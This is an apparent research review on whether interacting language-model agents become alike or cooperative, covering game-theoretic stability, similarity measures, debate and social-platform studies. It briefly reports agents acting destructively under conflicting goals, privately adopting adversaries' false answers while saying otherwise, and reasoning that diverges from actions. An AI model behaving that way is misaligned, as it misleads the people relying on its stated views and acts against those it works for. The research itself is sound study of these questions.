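# Do populations of language-model agents converge on a cooperative worldview?

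## What is a shared worldview, and when is it a stable attractor?

A language model is a program that takes some text and produces more text that plausibly follows. A language-model agent is such a model run with its own instructions, and often its own memory, so that it speaks or acts in turn with others. The instructions are text that the model reads first, and they may give the agent a name, a character, a goal or the rules of a game. The memory is also text, usually a record of recent messages or moves that the surrounding software adds to each new request. When researchers let a population of these agents interact for a long time, the agents' stated views and their ways of treating one another can become more alike. Whether that happens, whether the common view is cooperative, and whether it would survive a disturbance are separate questions, and good evidence on one may be no evidence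 on another.

In a typical experiment the model's parameters stay fixed, so anything one agent picks up from another is stored in the text it carries. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this, treating an agent's state as its assigned persona plus the last five rounds of conversation. All ten agents in each group run on the same model, so they differ only in this text.

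"Repeated interaction" covers several different arrangements. The simplest is conversation. Huang and colleagues' ten agents discuss a single factual question for sixteen rounds, each speaking once per round in an order that the experimenters reshuffle. In a repeated game, agents choose moves, receive payoffs and mostly remember outcomes. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses a repeated naming game in which two agents meet, each produces one of two possible words, and both gain if the words match. Agents start with empty memories and choose words based on their most recent encounters. The last arrangement runs over generations. An agent plays or talks, then writes down advice, a strategy or a statement of principles. A new agent with a blank memory receives that text in its instructions, so the two never need to meet.

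The arrangement affects how long an influence can last. A remark in a conversation stops influencing the agents directly once it falls outside their window of recent rounds, unless someone has repeated it since. Inherited text stays until someone rewrites it. The experimenter can also choose whose text to pass on, which allows selection.

### What an agent says, thinks, plans and does

A worldview is an agent's general beliefs about how others behave and how they should be treated, as expressed in its text. A simple example is "Most people return a favour, so it is worth making the first move." Some researchers use the word more broadly. In *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Wan (2025) asked 28 models to rate 640 statements about authority, equality, autonomy and fate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5. The nine models they discuss in most detail all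 averaged above 4.2 on the egalitarian statements, and most scored below the midpoint on the fatalistic ones. The ratings also changed when the prompt told a model how many of its peers had agreed with it, so the scores partly depend on what a model has been told about its peers.

A questionnaire records what an agent says, and an agent's public statements are both the easiest to collect and the easiest for other agents to influence. A researcher can reduce that influence by also asking the agent the same question in a separate call, whose answer the others never see. Huang and colleagues did this after every round of their discussions, some of which included three adversarial agents that kept asserting a false answer. In the turns that followed exposure to the false answer, the ordinary agents gave it privately 51.6% of the time but endorsed it publicly only 19.7% of the time. Someone reading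 only the transcript would have underestimated the adversaries' effect. The private answer is still only text that a model produces on request, so calling it a belief is an interpretation.

A third thing to measure is the strategy an agent writes before a game to plan its play throughout. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies in plain language, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They then had ChatGPT-4o turn each strategy into a short computer program. Anyone can inspect a written strategy and run it against any opponent before it does harm.

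An agent's moves depend on both its strategy and its partner. With the simplest of the three prompts that Willis and colleagues tried, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in nearly every round against one another but in only 37% of rounds against its aggressive strategies. An observer who saw only the moves might have taken the same strategies for two different populations. Conversely, two different instructions, "cooperative" and "neutral", produced nearly the same play.

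So a population can agree at one of these levels and differ at another. Such gaps appear even among models that never interact. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, had ten models from American and Chinese companies complete a standard values questionnaire and then choose between courses of action in 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The models were almost indistinguishable in the dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. But the correlation between the values the models professed and the values their choices expressed averaged only 0.32. The figure for human participants was 0.41, so the gap is not unique to models. These choices were still multiple-choice answers about what someone should do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing and doing widens once models act on their own, and that models that score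 well on tests of moral judgment can act destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure.

An agent's reasoning and actions can also diverge within a single decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studies this in poker, where a researcher can compute what a sound player would do. It tests separately whether the agent's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its move follows from the stated decision. The results for the two steps were very different. An experimenter who reads an agent's reasoning about trust and reciprocity therefore cannot assume that the reasoning produced the move.

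The study of the ten models also shows that agents can be alike without interacting, since each model answered alone. Homogenisation means that agents become more alike over time, so it can't occur in a population that starts out uniform, as ten copies of one model with similar instructions may well do. Attributing the likeness to interaction requires comparing the agents' answers with those from the first round or from agents that never met.

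### Cooperation and exploitation

The standard model of the choice between cooperation and exploitation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, the payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition that, in the repeated game, mutual cooperation must also score higher than taking turns exploiting each other. That condition holds here, because taking turns averages only 2.5 a round.

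Cooperation in this game means giving up the 2 extra points a defector would have gained, in return for a mutual benefit. A cooperative ideology is a worldview in which one should do this, usually on condition that others do the same. Exploitation means defecting against a cooperator, so that the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An exploitative ideology is a worldview in which one should seek that outcome. It works only while there are cooperators to exploit. Once everyone has adopted it, everyone gets 1 and makes the same moves as cooperators who have stopped trusting one another, so universal defection alone doesn't show which worldview the agents hold.

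Many experiments need more than two players. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the multiplier is 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 16 coins. If one player free rides by keeping all 10 coins while the others give everything, the free rider ends with 22 and the others with 12 each. Unlike in the two-player game, a player can't punish only the free rider by ceasing to contribute, because this hurts the other contributors just as much.

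In a related game, the collective-risk dilemma, everyone risks a loss if the group's contributions fall short of a target. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that if the prompt states both the target and the number of rounds, an agent can divide one by the other and contribute its equal share each time. It will look cooperative by the usual measures even if it ignores the risk and what the others are doing. To tell whether an agent is responding to these or following a default, the experimenter has to vary the incentives and the partners.

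In a common-pool game, the players draw on a shared stock that renews itself, such as fish in a lake. Suppose the lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever is left after each season's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five players can take 10 tonnes each every season indefinitely, but if each takes 20, the lake is empty after one season. Restraint corresponds to contribution in the public goods game, but an exhausted stock does not recover if the players later show restraint.

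Cooperation is always relative to a group. Suppliers that keep to an agreed high price are cooperating with one another in the sense of the table above, and their customers pay more as a result. Similarly, in the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the two suspects cooperate by keeping silent, and the prosecutor loses the case. A finding that a population of agents has become cooperative describes how its members treat one another. Outsiders may be worse off, and the game's payoffs don't include their losses.

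### Attractors, basins and stability

Judging whether a worldview lasts requires a description of how the population changes. At any moment the population has a state, such as the share of agents that hold a certain view, and a rule determines the next state. Agents may persuade one another, copy whoever earns more, or be replaced by successors. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the population moves to from nearby starting points. Its basin of attraction is all the starting points from which the population ends up there. The rule need not be biological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets "evolution" in this setting as any change in beliefs and norms over time.

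In the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), the mathematician John Milnor recalls his surprise when evolutionary biologists objected to the word "attractor" because it suggested to them a purpose steering events. He means only the places where typical trajectories go. He defines an attracting set as one that the rule maps onto itself, and for which trajectories that start close enough stay close and eventually approach the set.

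These conditions are independent, and Milnor gives an example that satisfies the last without the second. It amounts to a walker who always moves clockwise around a circular track, with steps that shrink to nothing at the starting line. The walker ends up at the line from any point on the track, but one placed just past it goes all the way round before coming back. A cooperative population of this kind would converge in every run, but after even the slightest lapse it would go through a full collapse before recovering. A population can also fail in the opposite way, where a small disturbance stays small but nothing corrects it.

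A ten-round prisoner's dilemma illustrates these ideas. The tit-for-tat strategy, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move, is about the shortest possible statement of a conditional cooperative ideology. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score 30 points each, while two constant defectors score 10 each. When tit-for-tat meets a constant defector, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The defector scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 14.

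| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection earns** | 14 | 10 |

Suppose a large population is paired at random, and a share *x* plays tit-for-tat while the rest always defect. The average tit-for-tat player earns 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*), or 9 + 21*x*. The average defector earns 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*), or 10 + 4*x*. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more when *x* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. If agents copy the strategy that earns more, tit-for-tat takes over from any starting share above that threshold and dies out from any share below it. Both uniform populations are attractors, because a lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 14 while the others earn 30, and a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 while the others earn 10.

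If the starting share of reciprocators were picked at random, reciprocity would win about 94% of the time. But a population with one reciprocator among a great many defectors starts inside the smaller basin, where defection wins. The boundary between the basins depends on how long the players expect to interact. With these payoffs, it lies at a reciprocator share of 1/(2*n* − 3) for a game of *n* rounds, which is a third for three rounds and about one in 2,000 for the thousand-round matches that Willis and colleagues ran. A reciprocator loses one point to a defector in the first round, and a longer game gives it more rounds to make up that loss by cooperating with other reciprocators.

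The payoffs and the boundary formula come from *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004). The paper is mainly about small populations, and most populations of language-model agents are small. Small populations differ in two ways. First, no agent plays against itself, so a 6% share of reciprocators is no longer enough for them to earn more than defectors. In a group of ten, a single reciprocator earns 9 per opponent, while the defectors earn about 10.4. With two reciprocators, the reciprocators earn 11.3 and the defectors 10.9. In a group of 24, it takes three reciprocators for them to earn more than the defectors.

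The other change is that copying in a small group is partly a matter of chance, so even a strategy at a disadvantage can get past the boundary. If payoffs made no difference, a lone newcomer's strategy would have a 1 in *N* chance of taking over a population of *N*. Nowak and colleagues find that when payoffs affect copying only weakly, a lone reciprocator has a better chance than this in a large enough population, provided the boundary lies below one third. With the ten-round payoffs, four agents are enough. All-defection can therefore be replaced in a small population, even though it is an attractor in an infinite one.

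### What a claim of stability has to show

To be a stable attractor, a cooperative worldview must be one that the population reaches from many starting points, returns to after a disturbance, defends against invasion and keeps over time. Convergence alone doesn't establish any of these, and some experimental designs make it almost inevitable. Willis and colleagues let agents with better scores replace others until every player had the same attitude, and an attitude that had died out could not come back. Each run had to end in uniformity whatever the payoffs were, so the informative result is which attitude won and how often.

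The outcome depends on the population's starting mix. With the simplest prompt and no random errors, populations using ChatGPT-4o's strategies became all aggressive in 14% of runs that started from an equal mix of the three attitudes, and in 66% of runs that started with two thirds of the players aggressive. Chance alone would have given 33% and 67%, so aggression was at a clear disadvantage in the first case but not in the second. Testing only the equal mix would have suggested that cooperation prevails. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a more thorough method, starting a mathematical model from many random mixtures and counting how many end at each equilibrium.

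Researchers need to take some care to make populations of language models start from different points. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had agents settle on a common name from a list of ten. In five models whose full records survive, the first twenty interactions all matched on the first name in the list, so the agents shared a habit before they had any history together. To test many starting points, researchers would shuffle the list. For a worldview, they would start some populations with a majority of suspicious or exploitative agents.

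To test whether a population returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, the experimenter alters the state of some agents, for example by inserting a few defections into their memories, and then leaves the population alone. Both how far the population strays and whether it comes back matter. The result can also depend on whether the experimenter measures strategies or moves. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they go on exploiting each other alternately until another mistake interrupts them. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes these quarrels as long and harmful to the players' payoffs. Both players still hold the same conditional strategy, so a measure of strategies would show no change, but their moves have not returned to steady cooperation, and each now averages 2.5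 points a round instead of 3.

An invasion is the spread of an initially rare strategy or view through a population that holds another. Unlike a disturbance, it involves newcomers that can multiply. The usual theoretical standard for resisting invasion is the evolutionarily stable strategy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, the established strategy must score higher against itself than any newcomer scores against it or, if those scores are equal, higher against the newcomer than the newcomer scores against itself. Tit-for-tat meets this standard against constant defection, since it scores 30 against itself and a constant defector scores only 14 against it. It fails against unconditional cooperation because all pairings among the two strategies give each player 30. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread, which can later let defectors in. Until a defector arrives,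 a population containing both strategies looks uniform because all its members make the same moves.

Resistance therefore always means resistance to a particular invader. *Forgiver Triumphs* warns that its cooperative equilibrium is stable partly because the model restricts the set of strategies, and cites a proof that without that restriction every strategy in the simultaneous game can be invaded indirectly. Worldviews written in ordinary language are about as unrestricted as strategies get, so an experimenter can only test a population against a list of challengers and report what was on the list. If the experimenter never introduces defectors, there is no way to tell whether the population would resist them. Under the standard equations, even unconditional cooperators in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma keep cooperating forever if nobody introduces a defector.

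Full agreement, by any measure, does not prove that a convention will resist change either. In the naming experiment, all 24 agents in one population held the same convention when six committed agents, who never switched, began to push a different name. After 162 interactions the new name had completely replaced the old one. This was one run with one model, and agents that cannot be persuaded are a harsher challenge than a rare view whose holders can be persuaded to drop it.

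Persistence over time takes the longest to test and is the easiest to skip. *Network topology shapes consensus* counts a population as having reached consensus once the rolling rate of successful matches passes 0.98, and records the round at which that happens. This is a sensible way to time when consensus forms, but it doesn't measure how long consensus lasts. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied finite populations in which tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and constant defection compete and new variants keep appearing. The populations oscillated among the three strategies. Researchers who stopped observing during a cooperative stretch would have reported a cooperative equilibrium. Observation has to last much longer than the population takes to change, and long enough for slow influences such as drift and mutation bias to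 add up.

A population that has stayed put for a long time has shown stability only under the rule of change it followed. Milnor proves that after any sufficiently small change to the rule, a compact attracting set still has an attracting set near it, but the new set may be far smaller. In one of his examples, the attracting set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and reducing the rule's output by any small fraction leaves only the point 0. Replacing the agents' model with a newer version changes the rule by an amount nobody knows in advance, so the tests have to be run again.

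## Do agents' stated views become more alike as they interact?

When language-model agents talk to each other, they tend after a while to stop raising new subjects and fall into a recognisable manner of talking. It is harder to tell whether their views also become more alike, because different measures of similarity can give opposite results for the same population.

### How researchers measure similarity

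Most studies start with text embeddings. An embedding model converts a passage into a list of numbers, often 384 of them, so that passages with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and compare two passages by the angle between their arrows. The cosine of that angle is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. If the distances between agents' messages are smaller in later rounds than in earlier ones, their writing has become more alike.

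Researchers who compare only the average post from day to day can mistake a stable average for convergence. If half the posts on a platform are about cooking and half are about share prices every day for a month, the average stays the same, but the posts are as varied as ever. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The daily average soon became almost constant, with a cosine similarity close to 1 between one day and another, while the typical similarity between two individual posts stayed low.

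Another measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct messages a set effectively contains. Four identical messages score 1, four unrelated ones score 4, and two unrelated pairs of identical messages score 2. The calculation divides the table of pairwise similarities by the number of messages, finds the eigenvalues of the result, and takes the exponential of their entropy. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared the score with the judgments of five experts, who decided which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse. The score agreed with the experts in 87% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the score can distinguish different ideas, but the comparison did not test whether it can distinguish agents who support an idea from agents who oppose it.

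Embeddings reflect a passage's subject, tone and phrasing as well as its claim, so two agents' embeddings can become more similar because their wording does, even if their positions don't. Suppose one agent begins with "Strangers take whatever you leave unguarded" and another with "Most people return a favour", which have no words in common. Twenty turns later the first agent writes "You raise an important point about trust, and on balance an agent should defect first," and the second writes the same sentence with "cooperate" in place of "defect". The two sentences share 13 of the 15 different words they use between them, but the agents disagree as much as before. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports a real case in which Grok 4.1 agents that argued opposite sides of a question ended with similar embeddings, although their stances remained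 different. Agents can also express similar positions in entirely different words. For example, "I keep my word as long as you keep yours" and "Tit for tat" recommend much the same conduct.

A researcher can measure position directly by assigning each agent a stance and calculating the entropy of the stances. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all stances, where *p* is the share of agents holding a given stance. Ten agents split evenly between two stances have an entropy of 1 bit, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47 bits, and unanimity gives 0. Entropy does not depend on which stance wins, so a wholly cooperative population and a wholly exploitative one both score 0. It also ignores how far apart the stances are, so a population split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" scores the same as one split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*,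 Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to using entropy for concepts, and prefer a measure that arranges concepts in a tree and counts neighbouring branches as nearly alike.

Another language model usually rates the agents' stances from their text, and it may score politeness as agreement. In Ko and Geiping's debates, a judging model gave two copies of Nemotron an average agreement score of 0.837 out of 1, although their instructions put them on opposite sides. The copies may have conceded the argument or only been courteous. Researchers can instead have each agent fill in a questionnaire, which gives a clear position but still only a stated one, and agents' private answers can differ from their public ones.

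### Conversations with no set topic

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest effort to measure convergence in conversation. Three copies of one model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or reward. Each agent had an assigned identity, a record of recent dialogue and a searchable store of its older interactions. The researchers ran this experiment three times with each of five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They split each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and calculated an embedding for each block.

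The agents kept using new words throughout, but the meaning of their text soon changed little. On average, the text of the last 500 rounds was at a cosine distance of only 0.192 from the text of the first ten. Separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly close in meaning. For comparison, Kong and colleagues had four models write on the topics of six open-ended Reddit discussions, at the same length. The human discussions moved 0.140 further from their starting points on the distance scale than the models' text did, and their Vendi scores, which measure diversity, were 0.313 higher after dividing by the number of passages.

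Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, but their figures suggest a modest change over time. When they compared equal amounts of text from early and late in the conversations, the same kind of Vendi score fell by 0.020 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038), much less than the gap between models and people. Most of the sameness was therefore present near the start, as one would expect from three copies of one model.

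The block embeddings also pool everything the three agents wrote, so they track the course of the conversation and are a poor measure of how far apart the speakers are. A conversation could stay on one subject while its participants became more divided about it. Kong and colleagues found the same early movement followed by levelling off when a single agent kept responding to its own text, so the pattern does not require interaction. In Chen and colleagues' groups, which discussed research proposals, the average position settled over successive rounds of a session while the ideas became more widely scattered around it.

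The narrowing was nevertheless hard to prevent. Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, mostly in 200-round conversations with three runs for each model and condition. The simpler remedies changed the prompts and personas, the permitted message length, how the software chose memories or words, and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The more drastic ones mixed models from different families, used versions with weaker safety training, changed the number of agents, switched to other multi-agent software, or inserted random material every 30 rounds. None reliably increased the range of meaning within a conversation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary by a factor of about 36, but its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

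Two of the remedies targeted commonly suspected causes more directly. The researchers altered the internal signals of one model to make it less eager to please, which reduced its bias toward compliance by 58% but did not change the narrowing. They also trained a model to produce diverse text. This made separate runs differ more from one another, but only because each run degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. With three runs per condition, the results are better evidence against large, dependable improvements than against small ones, which could easily have gone unnoticed.

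None of this suggests that models drift toward a cooperative outlook. Kong and colleagues scored early and late text on several scales, each built from pairs of antonyms. All four models they scored this way moved from making statements toward asking questions. On the scale from cooperation to competition, however, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini moved in opposite directions, while Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reliable change. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna also moved toward collectivism, while the other two moved toward individualism. These scales measure opinion only roughly, because an agent that condemns competition at length will use many words about competition.

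### Different models end in different places

If all models tended toward one common worldview, different models should become harder to tell apart the longer they talk. Ko and Geiping tested something close to this with seven models and 20 controversial social and policy topics from a debating website. Two agents discussed each topic for 20 turns, usually with one instructed to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play. Ko and Geiping computed an embedding of each response and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly the differences in how the agents approached the topic.

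In self-play, the models started close together and moved further apart the longer they talked. Each one ended in its own region, whatever the topic. The same pattern appeared when both agents had neutral instructions to discuss the topic, and when the researchers reran some of the debates with different random seeds.

Ko and Geiping's measure of separation between models is weaker evidence than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between a model's final responses and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final responses, and they take any result above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets includes the spread of both, so two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2. Half of the eight models in their table score less than that. The repeated debates are better evidence, as is a separate test by Kong and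 colleagues, who trained a simple classifier to recognise five models from their text and then applied it to new conversations of 1,000 rounds. The average probability it gave to the correct model ranged from 0.72 for GPT-4-mini to 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

The results don't rule out the topic influencing where a debate ends, because subtracting each topic's average removes most of that influence before the comparison. The remainder is a model's characteristic way of debating, which is recognisable across topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 was the most adversarial.

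When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the partners usually ended closer together than the same two models did in self-play. The researchers measured the reduction as

contraction = 1 − (distance between partners in mixed play ÷ distance between the same models in self-play).

Across 17 pairs, the distance between partners at the end was on average 23.6% smaller than in self-play. A reduction of 100% would mean that the partners finished in the same place. The distance shrank by 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew by 1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

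Some models also influenced their partners more than others did. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 66.5% of the way toward its partners, and Claude Haiku only 26.6%. Along with the change in the embeddings, Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

Mixed pairs usually ended partway along the line between their two self-play regions, but they also moved sideways by about 80% of its length. If two models had each moved 40% of the way along the line without moving sideways, they would have closed 80% of the gap, but the average contraction was far smaller. Some of the sideways movement may be ordinary variation, because each endpoint is a single final message, but the outcome was still not a simple average of the two models.

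After every turn, each agent rated its stance on the debate statement from 1 to 5. With neutral instructions, the models settled at different levels, with Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents moved toward neutrality from both sides. Some GPT agents instructed to oppose the statement became more supportive of it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive.

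These results are evidence against a single attractor shared by all models. A population of agents running on one model may settle into that model's usual manner, which an experimenter who studied only that population could mistake for a general result of interaction. In a mixed population, the outcome would depend on which models take part and which of them shift toward the others. The regions are also attractors only in a loose sense, because every debate on a topic began from the same neutral opening and nobody pushed a conversation away from its endpoint to see whether it would return. Twenty turns is also too short to show that the endpoint would last.

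### When every agent consults the same authority

Views can converge much more completely when agents get their information from one source. Qiu and colleagues used this setup to represent people who consult an AI system that has itself learned from people. They begin with a mathematical model in which *N* − 1 people and one adviser try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement, hears the adviser's estimate, and reports an updated estimate back. Nobody accounts for their own earlier reports already being part of the adviser's estimate, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

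The result depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's. When confidence passes from the people to the adviser and back again, it is multiplied by

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this exceeds 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while fresh measurements add only a fixed amount each round. The errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1 for this to happen. Because the early errors are random, the group can settle on a different value in each run.

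Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. They gave 100 GPT-4.1 nano agents initial beliefs from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, another copy of the model, which the agents treated as an expert, read all their beliefs and sent back a combined statement. The agents then revised their beliefs. After each round, GPT-4.1 rated every belief on a scale from 0 to 1, where the two ends were opposite extremes on the topic.

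In each of the four runs that Qiu and colleagues plot, the agents' beliefs were concentrated near either 0.1 or 0.9 after 200 rounds. In the run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two opposing camps, and their average belief rose from near 0.5 to about 0.9. Some agents reversed their views. One, for example, went from claiming that a shrinking workforce hurts innovation to claiming that a well-managed population decline benefits future generations. Others adopted more hedged versions of their original views. One went from blaming Donald Trump's lies for the poor state of public discourse to blaming society, politics and the media in general.

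The agents' convergence is unsurprising, since they all read the same statement in every round. The position they converged on is more informative, because a group that began at 0.5 would have stayed near 0.5 if the agents had only averaged one another's beliefs. Either the way the authority combined the beliefs or the way the agents rewrote them must have pushed the group to one side. In the mathematical model, repeated counting makes people overconfident, but it does not by itself favour the extremes.

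The end point also differed between runs, so groups that reached a strong consensus did not always settle on the same position. But the four runs covered four different topics, each with its own scale, so they do not show whether the same group could have ended at either extreme. Qiu and colleagues report the same movement to the extremes across eight runs with various topics and starting beliefs. To find out whether a single topic can lead to either extreme, researchers would have to repeat the run many times from the same starting beliefs and count how often the group ended at each one.

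Authority can also narrow a discussion even without an official adviser. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents write research proposals in 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. Proposals from groups of early-career researchers had an average Vendi score, a measure of diversity, of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. Groups with a senior leader also produced tightly clustered proposals. But senior characters produced more diverse proposals than junior ones when everyone spoke as an equal, so expertise alone did not cause the narrowing.

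### Agents on social platforms

Outside the laboratory, agents can choose whom to follow and what to discuss. Every account on Chirper.ai, a network similar to X, is an agent. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), people write a short description of each agent, and the platform runs it on one of several models. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

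Over time the agents' posts became less like their original descriptions and more like the posts of the agents to which they were connected. The similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold in a year, including among 4,805 agents that had no description. Similarity was measured as a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so it must have started below about 0.17, and the agents may not have been nearly identical even after the rise. Agents were also 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts. Hashemi and Macy tried to separate this preference from influence by tracking similarity from the moment of connection, but they acknowledge that their analysis is descriptive. Connected agents would also have grown more similar if all posts on the platform were becoming more alike for some other reason.

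The agents' political leanings provide little evidence of a single worldview. Hashemi and Macy instructed three versions of GPT-4o mini to judge as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, and had them vote on the leaning of each political post. They identified 7,185 agents that leaned liberal and 943 that leaned conservative. Interaction may not have caused this majority, because language models often lean liberal even when they answer alone. The agents also did not strongly favor following others with the same politics. Chirper.ai scored 0.13 and a human network scored 0.58 on a scale from 0, where political leaning makes no difference to who follows whom, to 1, where the political groups are completely separate.

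The two groups scored as more polarised than people, at 0.78 compared with 0.33 to 0.42, but Hashemi and Macy excluded agents without a clear leaning from this comparison. Agents' views of humans also clustered at two poles, favourable and hostile. Connected agents had come to write about similar topics, but the platform still contained opposing views.

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in January 2026 and grew much faster. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers 27,269 agents, which wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. Within three to five days the agents were discussing governance and trade and had founded religions. The best known, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine that consciousness is a kind of moulting. Posts friendly to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21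 to 1.

These figures are keyword counts, so they measure what agents wrote about, not whether any group governed itself or shared a faith. Crustafarianism's community had 51 subscribers. The agents' models were also trained on a great deal of text about religion and government, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents coordinated around shared beliefs or reproduced familiar patterns. The agents had few sustained conversations through which beliefs could have spread. Among pairs in which one agent had replied to the other, only 4.1% ever included a reply in return. Almost 89% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and 47.3% of the communities became inactive within an hour of their creation.

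Li, Li and Zhou tested for influence more directly by comparing an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on. Agents also did not move toward the platform's average or toward the kinds of post that had earned them more votes. However, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises research in which agents did shift toward content that received upvotes. Li, Li and Zhou's results may differ from those on Chirper.ai partly because one comment is a much smaller exposure than months of connection, and because Moltbook was new. Agents may also have joined the same communities because they were already alike.

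It is also uncertain how many posts the agents made on their own. Zhang and colleagues found that activity rose during North American and European working hours, and that 13.7% of accounts showed signs of coordination by a common owner, such as duplicate posts or numbered names. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate human involvement. The software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person has stepped in. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to count as autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the rest were unclear.

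A 44-hour shutdown tested the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Agents with irregular timing returned first, as the method would predict. Li then traced six widely noticed phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts showing signs of human involvement, one followed from the platform's design, and one was ambiguous. The claims of consciousness, the religion and the manifestos against humanity came mostly from accounts with signs of direct human prompting.

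The timing of an agent's posts is an imperfect guide to who wrote them. A technical fault can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and an owner can schedule promotional messages at regular intervals. Li found no significant relation between an agent's timing and the signs of promotion or human instruction in its text. An owner can also influence an agent's posts without interrupting it, by writing the configuration file that sets out its character.

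## Do agents hold the shared view or only repeat it?

If the last ten messages in an agent's prompt all recommend trusting strangers, the agent is likely to recommend it too, whatever it would have written without them. Ten agents prompted this way will look unanimous, but their agreement may only be the narrowing that Kong and colleagues also saw when a single agent kept responding to its own text.

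Agents keep what they pick up from each other as text, so it is useful to ask which part of that text a view depends on. A view that depends on other agents' recent messages will disappear when those messages are gone, while one that comes from the agent's own memory, its instructions or the model's training will carry over into the next conversation.

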